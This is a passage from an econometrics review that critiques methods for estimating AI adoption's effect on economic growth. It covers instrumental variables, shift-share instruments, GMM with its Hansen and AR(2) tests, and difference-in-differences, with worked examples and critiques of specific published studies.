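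Suppose countries that had 10 more broadband lines per 100 people in 2005 now have AI use that is 5 points higher and grow by 0.5 points more a year. The instrumental estimate attributes all the extra growth to AI, which gives 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 points of growth for each point of AI use. If early broadband still adds 0.3 points through online trade, software and digital skills, AI's true effect is (0.5 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.04 points.

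The problem would be smaller if broadband brought a one-time gain in income that was complete by 2015. But an early start may also have left a country with a larger software industry, which can still grow faster than the rest of the economy. Controlling for current broadband does not solve the problem either, because growth also affects broadband. The researcher would need a second instrument that affects broadband and AI in different proportions.

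*AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (Han, 2026), a preprint on 38 OECD countries, proposes early internet adoption and the rollout of digital infrastructure as instruments for AI. The outcome is scientific output rather than growth, but the same problem arises. Han argues that these factors are unlikely to affect scientific productivity except through AI. Yet the panel starts in 2000, and scientists were using the internet to find papers, share data and work with colleagues abroad long before they had language models.

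Han also builds the index of AI capability partly from internet penetration. Early internet adoption would therefore predict the index even if adoption had no connection with AI, so a high measured instrument strength would be little evidence that adoption predicts AI capability itself. The published results include no estimates that use these instruments. The headline finding, that one standard deviation more AI capability is associated with 18 to 25 percent more scientific output, comes from a regression with fixed effects.

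### Robots and industry exposure

Studies of industrial robots base their instruments on the work people did before robots arrived. In *Robots at Work*, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Their first instrument was the share of each industry's US working hours in 1980 that came from occupations with tasks robots later took over, such as welding and painting. Their second was how much each industry's work involved reaching and handling. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity.

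An industry's mix of tasks in 1980 can't be a response to a boom in the 1990s, but it could affect productivity in ways that don't involve robots, because factories full of welders and assemblers differ from schools and building sites in many ways. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner re-examined the data and found that the result depended heavily on comparing manufacturing with industries that used hardly any robots, and that the estimated productivity effects were smaller within manufacturing. Manufacturing also had more foreign competition, more offshoring and earlier computer control of machinery, so an instrument that mainly separates manufacturing from other industries may partly capture the effects of those differences.

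Industry data can also provide an instrument for a whole country or region, known as a shift-share instrument:

zᵢ = Σₖ sᵢₖmₖ

Here sᵢₖ is the share of country i's workers who were in industry k before the technology spread, and mₖ is the later increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry worldwide. Suppose this increase is 60 in car making and 10 in electronics. A country with 10 percent of its workers in cars and 2 percent in electronics has a predicted increase of 6.2 robots per thousand workers. If the shares are swapped, the predicted increase is 2.2.

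Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) used an instrument of this type for local labour markets in the United States. They used increases in robot use in European industries, so that an American boom could not drive them. A worldwide boom in car sales still could, because it would raise both robot purchases and output wherever people make cars.

Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift (2020) showed that such an instrument is valid if the industry shares are unrelated to other causes of the change in growth. Car-making countries must have had no other reason, such as a change in energy prices, to grow faster or slower than the rest. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel (2022) showed that the instrument can be valid even if the shares are related to such causes, as long as the industry increases are as good as random and there are many of them. Robots fit this second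 case poorly because a few industries buy most of them. If cars have 60 percent of the weight and four other industries have 10 percent each, the effective number of industry shocks is 1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5, however many countries are in the sample.

The usual standard errors can also be too small, because countries with similar industries tend to have similar shocks. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales (2019) assigned randomly generated shocks to American industries and tested for effects on regional employment. The usual test should have found a significant effect in 5 percent of the trials, but it found one in up to 55 percent.

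Murugan and colleagues' measure of AI exposure has the same form, with occupations in place of industries. It would look like a very strong instrument in a regression without controls, but only because it largely reflects a country's income. In their results, it no longer predicts AI use after controlling for income and white-collar work.

### Testing for strength

The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic, which tests whether the instruments predict technology after accounting for the controls. With a single instrument, F is the square of the ratio of its coefficient to its standard error. Jahangard and Pourahmadi's telephone coefficient is 7.53 times its standard error, which gives an F of 57. The standard error has to allow for correlation between a country's observations in different years, or F will be too high.

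Even a useless instrument predicts technology slightly by chance in any one sample, and the chance part of the prediction contains the same booms that biased the ordinary regression. With several weak instruments, the estimate therefore moves back towards the ordinary one, and its stated precision is wrong. A common rule of thumb requires a first-stage F-statistic above 10. Bazzi and Clemens cite a more lenient threshold from James Stock and Motohiro Yogo, under which an F above 5 gives reasonable confidence that the bias is less than 30 percent of the bias in ordinary least squares. David Lee and colleagues (2022) calculated that with a single instrument, F must be above 104.7 for the usual 95 percent confidence interval to be reliable in all cases.

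However, a high F-statistic is not evidence that an instrument meets the exclusion restriction. In 1999 Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer predicted the trade between each pair of countries from distance, size and borders, and used the sum of each country's predictions as an instrument for its total trade. Deij, Madsen and Puzzello repeated the exercise 1,000 times in *Does Trade Matter for Growth When the Geographical Instruments Are Randomly Generated?*, using invented distances, areas, populations and borders. Real trade should have been unrelated to this invented geography.

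When Deij and colleagues added up predictions only for pairs of countries that actually traded, trade had a significant positive effect on income in 96 to 100 percent of the runs, depending on the controls, and F was above 10 in 43 to 96 percent. The instrument in effect measured how many trading partners each country had, and richer countries have more. When they included predictions for all possible partners, they found a significant effect in at most 3 of the 1,000 runs.

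If an instrument is valid but weak, researchers can use the standard confidence set that Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin devised in 1949, which remains correct however weak the instrument is. The researcher picks a possible effect β₀, subtracts β₀T from growth, and tests whether the remainder is related to the instrument. A valid instrument is related to growth only through technology, so if β₀ is the true effect, the remainder should be unrelated to the instrument. The confidence set contains every β₀ that passes this test.

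The table applies both methods to the telephone example, now with sampling error. Countries with dense networks have 4 more broadband lines per 100 people and grow by 0.20 points more, with a standard error of 0.08 on the growth difference. Only the precision of the 4 lines varies between the rows. (The calculation assumes that the sampling errors in the two differences are unrelated.)

| First-stage F | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Anderson–Rubin 95% set |
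|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.009 to 0.091 | 0.011 to 0.096 |
| 7 | 0.05 | −0.004 to 0.104 | 0.010 to 0.207 |
| 3.3 | 0.05 | −0.017 to 0.117 | above 0.009, or below −0.63 |

The two methods nearly agree when F is 64, but the Anderson–Rubin set has no upper limit when F is 3.3. In that case, the usual interval makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. The Anderson–Rubin set excludes zero because growth clearly differs between the two groups, but the difference in broadband is so uncertain that the effect of each line could be enormous. The effect could also be strongly negative, since dense networks might have reduced broadband.

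### Allowing for a small violation

Few instruments in growth research satisfy the exclusion restriction exactly. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi, 2012) proposes that researchers state how large the violation could be by choosing a range for c, the instrument's direct effect on growth in the notation above. For each value of c, they subtract cz from growth and estimate β again. They then report an interval that covers all the resulting confidence intervals.

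Suppose that a dense telephone network could directly add between 0 and 0.1 points to growth. In the row of the table with an F of 64, the estimate then lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and the combined 95 percent interval runs from −0.015 to 0.091, which includes zero. A direct effect of about 0.04 points, a fifth of the growth difference between the two groups, is enough to make the result insignificant. Someone who thinks the old networks had no other benefits can still accept the original interval.

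The range for c should come from evidence where possible, and the broadband studies provide some for early internet and AI. In the example, 10 more early broadband lines were associated with 5 points more AI use and 0.5 points more growth. The lines' direct effect on growth could be anything from zero to 0.9 points, if we take the lower of the two figures from Czernich and colleagues as the maximum. The effect of each point of AI use on growth would then be between −0.08 and 0.10 points, even before allowing for sampling error. If the direct effect is at most 0.1 points, the range narrows to between 0.08 and 0.10.

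## Can past values of the data serve as instruments?

Good outside instruments are rare, so many researchers use past values of the panel data instead. A country's AI use in 2023 can't be a response to an unforeseen boom in 2024, and it may help predict how AI use changed afterwards. Growth economists apply this idea through the generalized method of moments (GMM), which is also the usual remedy for Nickell bias in short panels.

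Difference GMM, which Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond published in 1991, uses past levels of income and technology to predict later changes. System GMM, which Richard Blundell and Bond developed in 1998 from earlier work by Arellano and Olympia Bover, also uses past changes to predict later levels.

### Predicting changes from earlier levels

With y as the logarithm of income per person, the growth equation is:

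yᵢₜ = ρyᵢₜ₋₁ + βTᵢₜ + αᵢ + εᵢₜ

Difference GMM subtracts each period's equation from the next one, which removes the country fixed effect αᵢ. With Δ for the change since the previous period, this gives:

Δyᵢₜ = ρΔyᵢₜ₋₁ + βΔTᵢₜ + (εᵢₜ − εᵢₜ₋₁)

Least squares would still give the wrong answer. In the equation for 2025, the error contains the 2024 shock with a minus sign. A good harvest in 2024 also raised growth in 2024, which is now a regressor, and it may have led firms to buy AI that year. The researcher therefore goes back to 2023. Income and AI use in 2023 came before both shocks, so if nobody could predict the shocks, they should be unrelated to the error:

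E[yᵢₜ₋₂(εᵢₜ − εᵢₜ₋₁)] = 0

E[Tᵢₜ₋₂(εᵢₜ − εᵢₜ₋₁)] = 0

Here E is the average over all countries. Economists call these equations moment conditions. The same conditions hold for 2022 and every earlier year.

To see how a moment condition produces an estimate, leave out technology and measure everything as a deviation from the year's average. The error is then Δyᵢₜ − ρΔyᵢₜ₋₁. Putting this into the condition for income and solving for ρ gives:

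ρ = E[yᵢₜ₋₂Δyᵢₜ] / E[yᵢₜ₋₂Δyᵢₜ₋₁]

T. W. Anderson and Cheng Hsiao proposed this estimator in 1982. GMM uses many more conditions than there are coefficients, so no choice of ρ and β can satisfy them all exactly in a sample. The estimates are the values that minimize a weighted sum of the squared violations. The two-step version first makes a rough estimate, then uses the resulting errors to give less weight to the noisier conditions.

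### Why persistent series cause trouble

The estimate of ρ divides by the relationship between a country's income and its next change. If that relationship is close to zero, the instrument is weak. Once incomes have settled around their long-run levels, the share of the variation in one period's change that the previous level explains is:

R² = w(1 − ρ) / 2

where w is the share of the variation in income levels that lies within countries rather than between them.

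| Persistence ρ | All variation within countries (w = 1) | One tenth within countries (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.25% |

When ρ is 0.95, income hardly returns towards its long-run level, so nearly all of the next change is a new shock that the past level can't predict. National incomes are about that persistent, and most of their variation is between countries.

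Weak instruments bias GMM towards the flawed estimates it is meant to replace. Least squares without country effects overstates ρ, because lasting differences between countries look like persistence, and fixed effects understate it. As Bazzi and Clemens explain, a sound GMM estimate of ρ should lie between the two, which gives a rough check on the results.

### The assumption about starting conditions

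System GMM keeps the differenced equation and adds the original equation in levels, with the previous change as the instrument:

E[Δyᵢₜ₋₁(αᵢ + εᵢₜ)] = 0

The fixed effect αᵢ is still in this equation, so past growth is a valid instrument only if it is uncorrelated with αᵢ. This can hold even though αᵢ adds to a country's income in every period. Roodman (2007), in *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments*, uses two simulated cases to show when it does.

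Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the fixed effect is 0.2 in country A and 0.8 in country B. Without random shocks, income eventually settles at αᵢ / (1 − ρ), which is 1 in A and 4 in B. If both countries start at zero, A grows by 0.2 in the first period and B by 0.8. Growth is higher where the fixed effect is higher, so the condition fails. If A still starts at zero but B starts at 3, each country is one unit below its long-run level, both grow by 0.2, and the condition holds. In general, the condition requires that a country's distance from its long-run income at the start of the data be unrelated to its fixed effect.

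Violations fade as countries approach their long-run levels. After 15 periods, 3.5 percent of the original gap remains if persistence (ρ) is 0.8, but 46 percent remains if it is 0.95. High persistence is the main reason to prefer system GMM to difference GMM, but it also makes violations last longer. Roodman finds it easy to imagine that countries' fixed effects were related to their distance from long-run income in 1960 or 1970, when many growth panels begin.

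If the researcher instruments technology in the same way, past changes in technology must also be unrelated to the fixed effect, which is hard to believe for AI. Few EU firms used AI as recently as 2023, so the countries with the highest use today, such as Denmark, are mostly those where it has risen fastest. Recent changes in AI use are therefore almost as closely related to institutions, skills and income as the level is.

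### What the Hansen and AR(2) tests can detect

Authors usually defend GMM results with two tests. The Hansen test checks whether the instruments agree with one another. It needs more instruments than coefficients, because otherwise the estimator satisfies every condition exactly and there is nothing left to test. The test statistic is:

J = N m′S⁻¹m

where N is the number of countries, m lists the average violation of each condition, and S contains the estimated variances and covariances of those violations. If all the instruments are valid, J follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus the number of coefficients. A low p-value means that the instruments contradict each other more than chance would explain.

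A high p-value on the Hansen J test means only that the test found no clear conflict among the instruments. If some countries have a long investment boom, their AI use two, three and four years ago may all be related to it. These instruments would then bias the estimate in much the same direction, and the test might not detect the problem. Roodman also objects to treating any p-value above 0.05 or 0.10 as a pass. Even 0.25 concerns him, because valid instruments would produce a J at least as large as the one observed only one time in four. A difference-in-Hansen test measures how much J rises when the researcher adds a suspect group of instruments, such as those for the levels equation.

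The AR(2) test checks whether shocks persist. The differenced errors for 2025 and 2024 both contain the 2024 shock, so they should be negatively correlated. The differenced errors for 2025 and 2023 have no shock in common, so they should be uncorrelated. If they are correlated, income in 2023 may also be correlated with the 2024 shock, which would make it an invalid instrument.

The test has little power when shocks are persistent, which is when it is most needed. If a share φ of each shock carries over to the next period, the correlation between differenced errors two periods apart is −φ(1 − φ)/2, assuming the regression's coefficients are right. This is −0.125 when φ is 0.5, −0.08 when φ is 0.8 and only −0.02 when φ is 0.95. With 100 countries and one pair of errors for each, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.1, so the test could easily miss even the strongest of these correlations.

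The AR(2) test also cannot detect foresight. If firms buy AI in preparation for next year's boom, AI use in 2023 is correlated with the 2024 shock, so it is not a valid instrument for the 2025 equation. The AR(2) test does not detect this when each shock lasts only one year, because the shocks are then uncorrelated over time. The Hansen test might detect it, because AI use in 2022 is still a valid instrument. If firms look several years ahead, AI use in 2022 is invalid too.

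### Too many instruments

Software for difference GMM normally creates a separate instrument for every combination of period and lag. With T periods, each variable gets (T − 1)(T − 2)/2 instruments, or 10 for six periods, 36 for ten and 91 for fifteen. A regression with several such variables can have more instruments than countries.

Using many past values as instruments can bias the estimates, because together they can reproduce the technology variable, including the effect of economic booms that they are supposed to remove. If there are as many instruments as observations, they predict technology perfectly and the method becomes ordinary least squares. In simulations by Frank Windmeijer with 100 units and eight periods, reducing the instruments from 28 to 13 cut the average bias by 40 percent.

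Two-step GMM also makes estimates look more precise than they are. Windmeijer devised a widely used correction for this in 2005.

Using many instruments also weakens the Hansen test, which is the problem readers are least likely to notice. With 91 instruments, the matrix S has 4,186 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from 100 countries. When Clive Bowsher simulated panels of that size with valid instruments, the test never rejected them, though it should have done so by chance in 5 percent of cases. A p-value of 1.000 is therefore a warning sign that the test is weak.

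Researchers can reduce the number of instruments by using only recent lags or by "collapsing" the instruments, which means using one for each lag length instead of one for each lag in each period. With ten periods, collapsing replaces 36 instruments with 8.

In Roodman's simulations, using fewer instruments helped the Hansen test detect when system GMM was invalid. He generated 500 panels of 100 units with starting conditions that made system GMM invalid. With 20 periods and the full set of instruments, the test never detected the problem, and its average p-value was 1.000. With collapsed instruments and a single lag, the test almost always detected it, and the average p-value was 0.017. The smaller set made estimates less precise but did not increase the bias.

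### Two published results that changed

Roodman then repeated two well-known growth studies. Kristin Forbes (2000) had used difference GMM on 45 countries between 1975 and 1995 and found that higher income inequality led to faster growth in the following five years. Roodman's closest replication had 80 instruments for 138 observations.

| Instruments | Number | Coefficient on inequality | t-statistic | Hansen p-value |
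|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 80 | 0.0032 | 2.12 | 1.00 |
| Most recent valid lag only | 30 | 0.0026 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| Collapsed | 30 | 0.0032 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed, most recent valid lag only | 10 | 0.0026 | 0.57 | – |

The coefficient hardly changed but became insignificant because the estimates were less precise, so the exercise does not rule out an effect of inequality. It does show that the evidence for an effect depended on a large set of instruments that the Hansen test could not check. The instruments were also weak, since past inequality explained only 4 percent of the variation in later changes in inequality. Roodman suggests another explanation for the original finding. Financial crises may hurt the poor most and then be followed by recoveries, so faster growth would follow a rise in inequality without being caused by it.

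Roodman's replication of Ross Levine, Norman Loayza and Thorsten Beck (2000) gives stronger evidence of invalid instruments. They used system GMM to argue that financial development raises growth, and were careful to use only one lag. With 75 instruments for 77 countries, a difference-in-Hansen test of the instruments based on past growth gave a reassuring p-value of 0.97. When Roodman collapsed the set to 19 instruments, the p-value fell to 0.001. Private credit still had a significant effect, but not when he dropped the levels equation and used difference GMM. He accepts that finance and growth are correlated and doubts only that the method identified the cause.

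### Testing GMM when the true effect is known

Valid instruments can still fail if they are weak. Bazzi and Clemens tested this by simulating panels in which one variable, such as technology, has a true coefficient of 0.3 in the growth equation. They ran each case 500 times and set the starting conditions so that the assumption behind system GMM held, which meant that any serious error would come from weak instruments or the size of the sample.

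They varied the persistence of the growth determinant from zero to almost one. To vary endogeneity, they set the correlation between its shocks and those to growth at −0.1, −0.5 or −0.9. They also gave the shocks a variance of 1, 10 or 100. The negative correlations biased the estimate downward, whereas a boom that raises AI spending would normally bias it upward.

Difference GMM performed badly throughout. It never both ruled out zero and remained compatible with the true effect of 0.3, and it often rejected the true value when endogeneity was strong.

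System GMM did better. It rejected the true value only when the growth determinant had low persistence. But unless persistence was very high, it could not rule out zero, so in many cases a researcher would have missed a real effect. Some estimates were negative. The results were much the same when Bazzi and Clemens raised the persistence of the outcome from 0.2 to 0.8.

GMM has no standard test of instrument strength, so Bazzi and Clemens put the same instruments into two-stage least squares, separately for the equations in differences and in levels, and computed first-stage F statistics. The GMM estimates were poor when the F statistics were below roughly 4. In the data from a published study by Levine and colleagues, the instruments were far too weak in both equations, and collapsing them weakened them further. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a large set of instruments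 that reproduces the original bias and a small set that predicts too little. The instruments in a longer panel by Ricardo Hausmann, Jason Hwang and Dani Rodrik were relatively strong until Bazzi and Clemens collapsed them.

### Gonzales's study of AI patents

Gonzales was among the first to use GMM to study AI and national growth. The data cover 1970 to 2019 in ten five-year periods. The main regressions relate growth to the logarithm of AI patents per million people and control for past growth, past income, investment, government spending, trade and several other factors.

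| Method | Coefficient (standard error) | Extra annual growth if AI patents double |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.178 (0.067) | 0.12 points |
| Fixed effects | 0.264 (0.078) | 0.18 points |
| Anderson–Hsiao | 0.246 (0.089) | 0.17 points |
| GMM | 0.275 (0.152) | 0.19 points |

The last column multiplies each coefficient by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling AI patents is associated with about 0.18 percentage points of extra growth a year. This growth gain fades as income rises, and the fixed-effects estimates imply that income ends up about 10 percent higher. The coefficient of 0.223, which gives 0.15 points, comes from a separate least-squares regression on advanced economies.

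The four methods give similar estimates, but their agreement does little to confirm the result. The GMM estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval for a doubling runs from −0.02 to 0.40 points. It is also close to the fixed-effects estimate. This could be because the instruments are valid and endogeneity is small, or because weak or numerous instruments failed to remove the bias.

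The coefficients in the table apply only to countries with incomes below $10,000 per person, because the regressions include an interaction between AI patents and advanced-economy status. In the GMM regression, the interaction is −0.227, so the coefficient for advanced economies is 0.275 − 0.227, or about 0.05. Doubling patents in those economies adds only 0.03 points.

Separate regressions for the two groups give the opposite result, with larger coefficients in advanced economies. The fixed-effects coefficient is 0.367 in advanced economies and 0.087 in the rest, and the GMM coefficients are 0.299 and 0.265. Only the coefficients for advanced economies are significant. Gonzales concludes that the effect is more robust in advanced economies, whereas Venturini found a larger effect in poorer countries. At least 14 countries appear in both groups, presumably because most of them grew past the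 threshold, so the split itself depends on growth.

The results also differ by period. GMM gives an insignificant −0.186 for 1970–1994 and 0.741 for 1995–2019. With the later estimate, doubling AI patents would add half a percentage point to growth every year. Gonzales attributes the change to more and better AI patents in later years. That may be part of the reason, but fixed effects give only 0.207 for the same years, so much of the jump comes from the method.

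### How Gonzales chose the instruments

The main GMM regression has 65 instruments for 122 countries. The Hansen p-value is 0.426 and the AR(2) p-value is 0.661, so the instruments pass both tests. Gonzales followed a rule of thumb to use fewer instruments than countries. But Roodman's work suggests that this is not enough to keep the Hansen test reliable, and the 75 instruments in the finance study would also have satisfied the rule.

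The method of choosing lags is a more serious problem. Gonzales allowed up to five lags and required the regression to pass both tests, while also considering the explanatory power of AI patents and the controls. A test loses much of its value once a researcher has used it to select the regression. If five specifications are all invalid and each has an independent 30 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 83 percent of the time. Considering explanatory power could also favour a specification in which AI patents appear to matter. Reporting the coefficient for every lag length would show how much the choice affected the result.

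### Scientific citations as an instrument

Gonzales also tried an instrument from outside the growth equation, the number of scientific papers and other non-patent publications that a country's patents cite. The argument is that scientific knowledge helps inventors but raises output only after someone has turned it into a technology. In a smaller sample of 65 countries, this instrument gave a coefficient of 0.499 (standard error 0.256), or 0.35 points of growth for a doubling of AI patents.

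The citation count used as the instrument depends on the patent count used as the technology indicator. If each patent cites three papers and a boom raises the number of patents from 100 to 120, citations rise from 300 to 360, so the instrument also reflects the boom. Using the average number of citations per patent would avoid this arithmetic link, but the exclusion restriction would remain doubtful. Better research universities could affect both that average and growth, because they train engineers and doctors as well as inventors.

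The tests do not establish whether the instruments are valid. The instruments are this period's citations and last period's, so they share the same flaw and may produce similar estimates even if both are invalid. One test rejects the hypothesis that they are unrelated to patents, but they could still be weak. Another finds no significant difference between the estimates with and without instruments (p = 0.605). Gonzales takes this as support for the instruments, but the test assumes that they are valid, and citations with the same bias as patents would give the same result.

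A GMM regression on the same 65 countries has 46 instruments and a Hansen p-value of 0.983, which is suspicious given Roodman's results.

### AI readiness and productivity in the EU

Kjosevski and colleagues have only six years of data for 27 EU countries. They describe the outcome as growth in output per worker, but its values range from 30 to 177, so they must be levels. The regressions use the logarithm of these values. The technology indicator is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights.

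That index measures how prepared a government is to use AI in public services, not how much firms use it. *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019) combined eleven indicators. Only two were specifically about AI: whether a country had a national AI strategy and how many AI start-ups it had. Others covered government effectiveness, digital skills and the private sector's capacity to innovate. A coefficient on this index therefore includes the effects of institutions and skills as well as AI.

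The accepted version of the article still has the placeholder "X%" where the effect of one index point should be. Readers can calculate the effect of ten points from the results table, both in the same year (10β) and in the long run (10β / (1 − ρ)). The table below converts the results from logarithms into percentages.

| Method | β | ρ | Effect in the same year | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
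| Fixed effects | 0.0018 | 0.520 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Difference GMM | 0.00327 | 0.908 | 3.3% | 43% |
| System GMM | 0.0010 | 1.003 | 1.0% | no meaningful value |

The long-run effects differ by a factor of eleven, mainly because the estimates of persistence differ. The fixed-effects figure is probably too low. With so few years, Nickell bias would turn a true persistence of 0.9 into an estimate of about 0.44, and the reported 0.520 (standard error 0.142) is consistent with that bias. The difference GMM figure is extremely uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for its ρ runs from 0.43 to 1.38, so the long-run effect could be as low as 6 percent or have no limit.

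System GMM is the article's preferred method, but its estimate of ρ is above 1. Taken literally, this means any gain in productivity keeps growing forever, so there is no long-run level to calculate. The formula would give −3.3 in logarithms, or a fall of 96 percent, which is absurd for a positive effect. With a standard error of 0.023, the true ρ could well be slightly below 1. If it were 0.957, the lower end of the confidence interval, ten index points would raise productivity by 26 percent in the long run.

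Kjosevski and colleagues prefer system GMM partly because difference GMM tends to underestimate persistence when instruments are weak. When that happens, the difference GMM estimate is typically below the fixed-effects estimate, but theirs is well above it. A sound estimate should lie between the fixed-effects and least-squares estimates. Their system GMM estimate is slightly above the least-squares estimate of 0.997, but the gap is too small to prove bias.

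They also describe the effect of AI readiness as significant with every method, but in the least-squares regression the coefficient is 0.0003 and the standard error is the same size. The system GMM regression has a Hansen p-value of 0.208 and an AR(2) p-value of 0.106. Neither p-value is reassuring by Roodman's standard, and the results table does not give the number of instruments. With six years of data, the full set for system GMM is 14 instruments per variable, so two variables would produce 28, more than the number of countries. Kjosevski and colleagues limited the lags to two or three in most regressions to avoid this.

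### A change of scale in the readiness index

Kjosevski and colleagues state that the index runs from 0 to 100, but the lowest value in their data is 5.273, which was Croatia's score in the 2019 edition and the lowest of any EU country that year. Miller and Stirling converted each of the eleven indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and added them, so the highest possible score was 11. Singapore ranked first in the world with 9.186.

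The EU average in 2019 was 6.8. If the data include all 27 countries' scores for that year, the other years must average about 68 to produce the reported mean of 57.7. The apparent tenfold rise is almost entirely a change of units, and it accounts for close to 90 percent of the variance that the article reports for the index.

The damage to the regressions depends on how they use the 2019 scores. Every regression includes the previous year's productivity, so estimation can't start before 2020. The 131 observations in the fixed-effects regression are consistent with this, since 27 countries over five years would give at most 135. Unless the regressions use lagged values of the index, which the results table does not indicate, the 2019 scores drop out of the least-squares and fixed-effects regressions.

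Past values of the index could still enter the GMM regressions as instruments. System GMM would use the change in the index from 2019 to 2020 to help predict its level in 2021. Denmark scored 8.6 in 2019 and Romania 5.5. If they had scored 75 and 55 on the new scale in 2020, their calculated changes would be 66.4 and 49.5. Denmark's larger change would mostly reflect its higher level of readiness, not faster progress. Countries with high readiness also tend to have lasting productivity advantages, so this instrument would violate the assumption that past changes are unrelated to the fixed effects.

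The article does not make clear whether the index was among the variables instrumented with lags. If it was not, the change of scale does not harm the GMM estimates, but they also do not correct for productive countries becoming more ready for AI.

Multiplying the 2019 scores by 100/11 would not make them comparable with later scores, because *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) introduced a new method with 33 indicators. Missing data had also lowered some countries' 2019 scores. Miller and Stirling thought that China, which ranked 20th, belonged at or near the top. The safest correction is to use the index only from 2020, which leaves even fewer past values to use as instruments in difference GMM.

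## Can difference-in-differences work when AI reaches every country at once?

Difference-in-differences compares the change in countries that received a technology with the change in those that did not. It needs a comparison group without the technology, but not an instrument or past values of the data. Such a group is hard to find for generative AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on the same day in November 2022. Researchers therefore look for places that lost access to AI, or compare heavy users with light users.

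### Two groups and two periods

Suppose that a new AI tool goes on sale in some countries and not in others.

| Countries | Output per worker before | Output per worker after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | $60,000 | $64,200 | 7% |
| Without the tool | $40,000 | $42,000 | 5% |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 2 percentage points:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

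*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023), a review of recent work on the method, shows that a regression gives the same number if it includes country and year fixed effects and a variable that equals 1 for treated countries after treatment and 0 otherwise.

The answer is right if output per worker in the first group would also have risen by 5 percent without the tool. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It can hold even if the seller chose the first group for its wealth, but it fails if those countries were about to grow faster anyway.

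The parallel-trends assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. If output per worker would have risen by the same $2,000 in both groups, the effect is $2,200, or 3.7 percent of the starting level. When growing economies start from different levels, their trends can't be parallel in both dollars and percentages. Growth researchers usually work in logarithms, which amounts to assuming that trends are parallel in percentages.

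Difference-in-differences also assumes that nobody responds to the tool before it arrives. If firms had already reorganised for it and gained 1 percent, the "before" figure would be too high and the estimate about one percentage point too low.

### Countries that adopt at different dates

Most technologies arrive in different countries at different times. For years, researchers handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression. Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison of two groups over two periods. Some of those comparisons use countries that already have the technology as the control group.

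In this example, country A adopts in period 2 and country B in period 3. The technology raises productivity by 1 percent in the period of adoption and by 2 percent one period later, and nothing else changes.

| Country | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In period 2, comparing A with B gives 1, the correct answer. In period 3, B gains one point by adopting, but A also gains one point because its effect is still growing, so comparing B with A gives zero. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives 0.5, although every effect in the table is at least 1. If A's effect had grown to 4 in period 3, the second comparison would give −2 and the regression −0.5, so a technology that helped both countries would appear harmful.

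The fault disappears if each country's effect stays constant after adoption, even if the effect is larger in some countries than in others. AI's effect is unlikely to stay constant, because firms take time to learn how to use it and the models improve every few months.

### Comparing only with countries not yet treated

The repairs discard the comparisons with countries that are already treated. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of countries that adopted at the same time, in each later period:

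effect(g, t) = average change in group g from period g − 1 to t − average change over the same periods in countries still untreated at t

Here g is the period in which the group adopted. If we add to the example a country C that never adopts, the effects are 1 and 2 for A and 1 for B. The researcher can average these by time since adoption, which gives 1 in the first period and 2 in the second and shows the effect growing. Averaging by adoption date instead would show whether the countries that gain most adopt first.

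De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, compare countries whose treatment changes between two consecutive periods with countries that started with the same treatment and kept it. In the example, their method compares A with B and C in period 2, and B with C in period 3. Both comparisons give 1, the effect on arrival. The method also works for treatments that can end, such as a temporary ban.

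Both methods need country C in period 3. Once every country has the technology, no comparison group remains, and *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) recommends dropping all later periods. For generative AI, that would remove every period after the launch, so its effect could not be estimated.

### When treatment is a matter of degree

The alternative is to compare countries by how much AI they use. This requires an assumption that Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, call strong parallel trends. Ordinary parallel trends concerns only what would have happened without AI. The stronger version also requires that countries that chose little AI would, on average, have gained as much from any given level of AI use as countries that chose a lot.

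Suppose two countries would have grown equally without AI. The first reaches 10 percent AI use and gains 1 percent in productivity. The second has better data and managers, so it reaches 30 percent and gains 6 percent. Dividing the difference in gains by the difference in use gives 5 / 20 = 0.25 percent for each extra point of use. But each point added an average of 0.1 percent in the first country and 0.2 percent in the second. The estimate is too high because it also includes the effect of the second country's greater skill in using AI.

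Countries with almost no AI use could serve as an approximate untreated group, but most of them are very poor. Burundi's economy, for example, probably wouldn't follow a path parallel to Luxembourg's even without AI.

### Undersea cables in Africa

Before 2009, most African countries relied on slow satellite links or old cables for internet access. Ten new undersea cables reached the continent between 2009 and 2012. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) used the cables' arrival to study jobs in 12 countries. They compared people who lived next to a national fibre-optic line with people slightly further away, before and after a cable connected their country.

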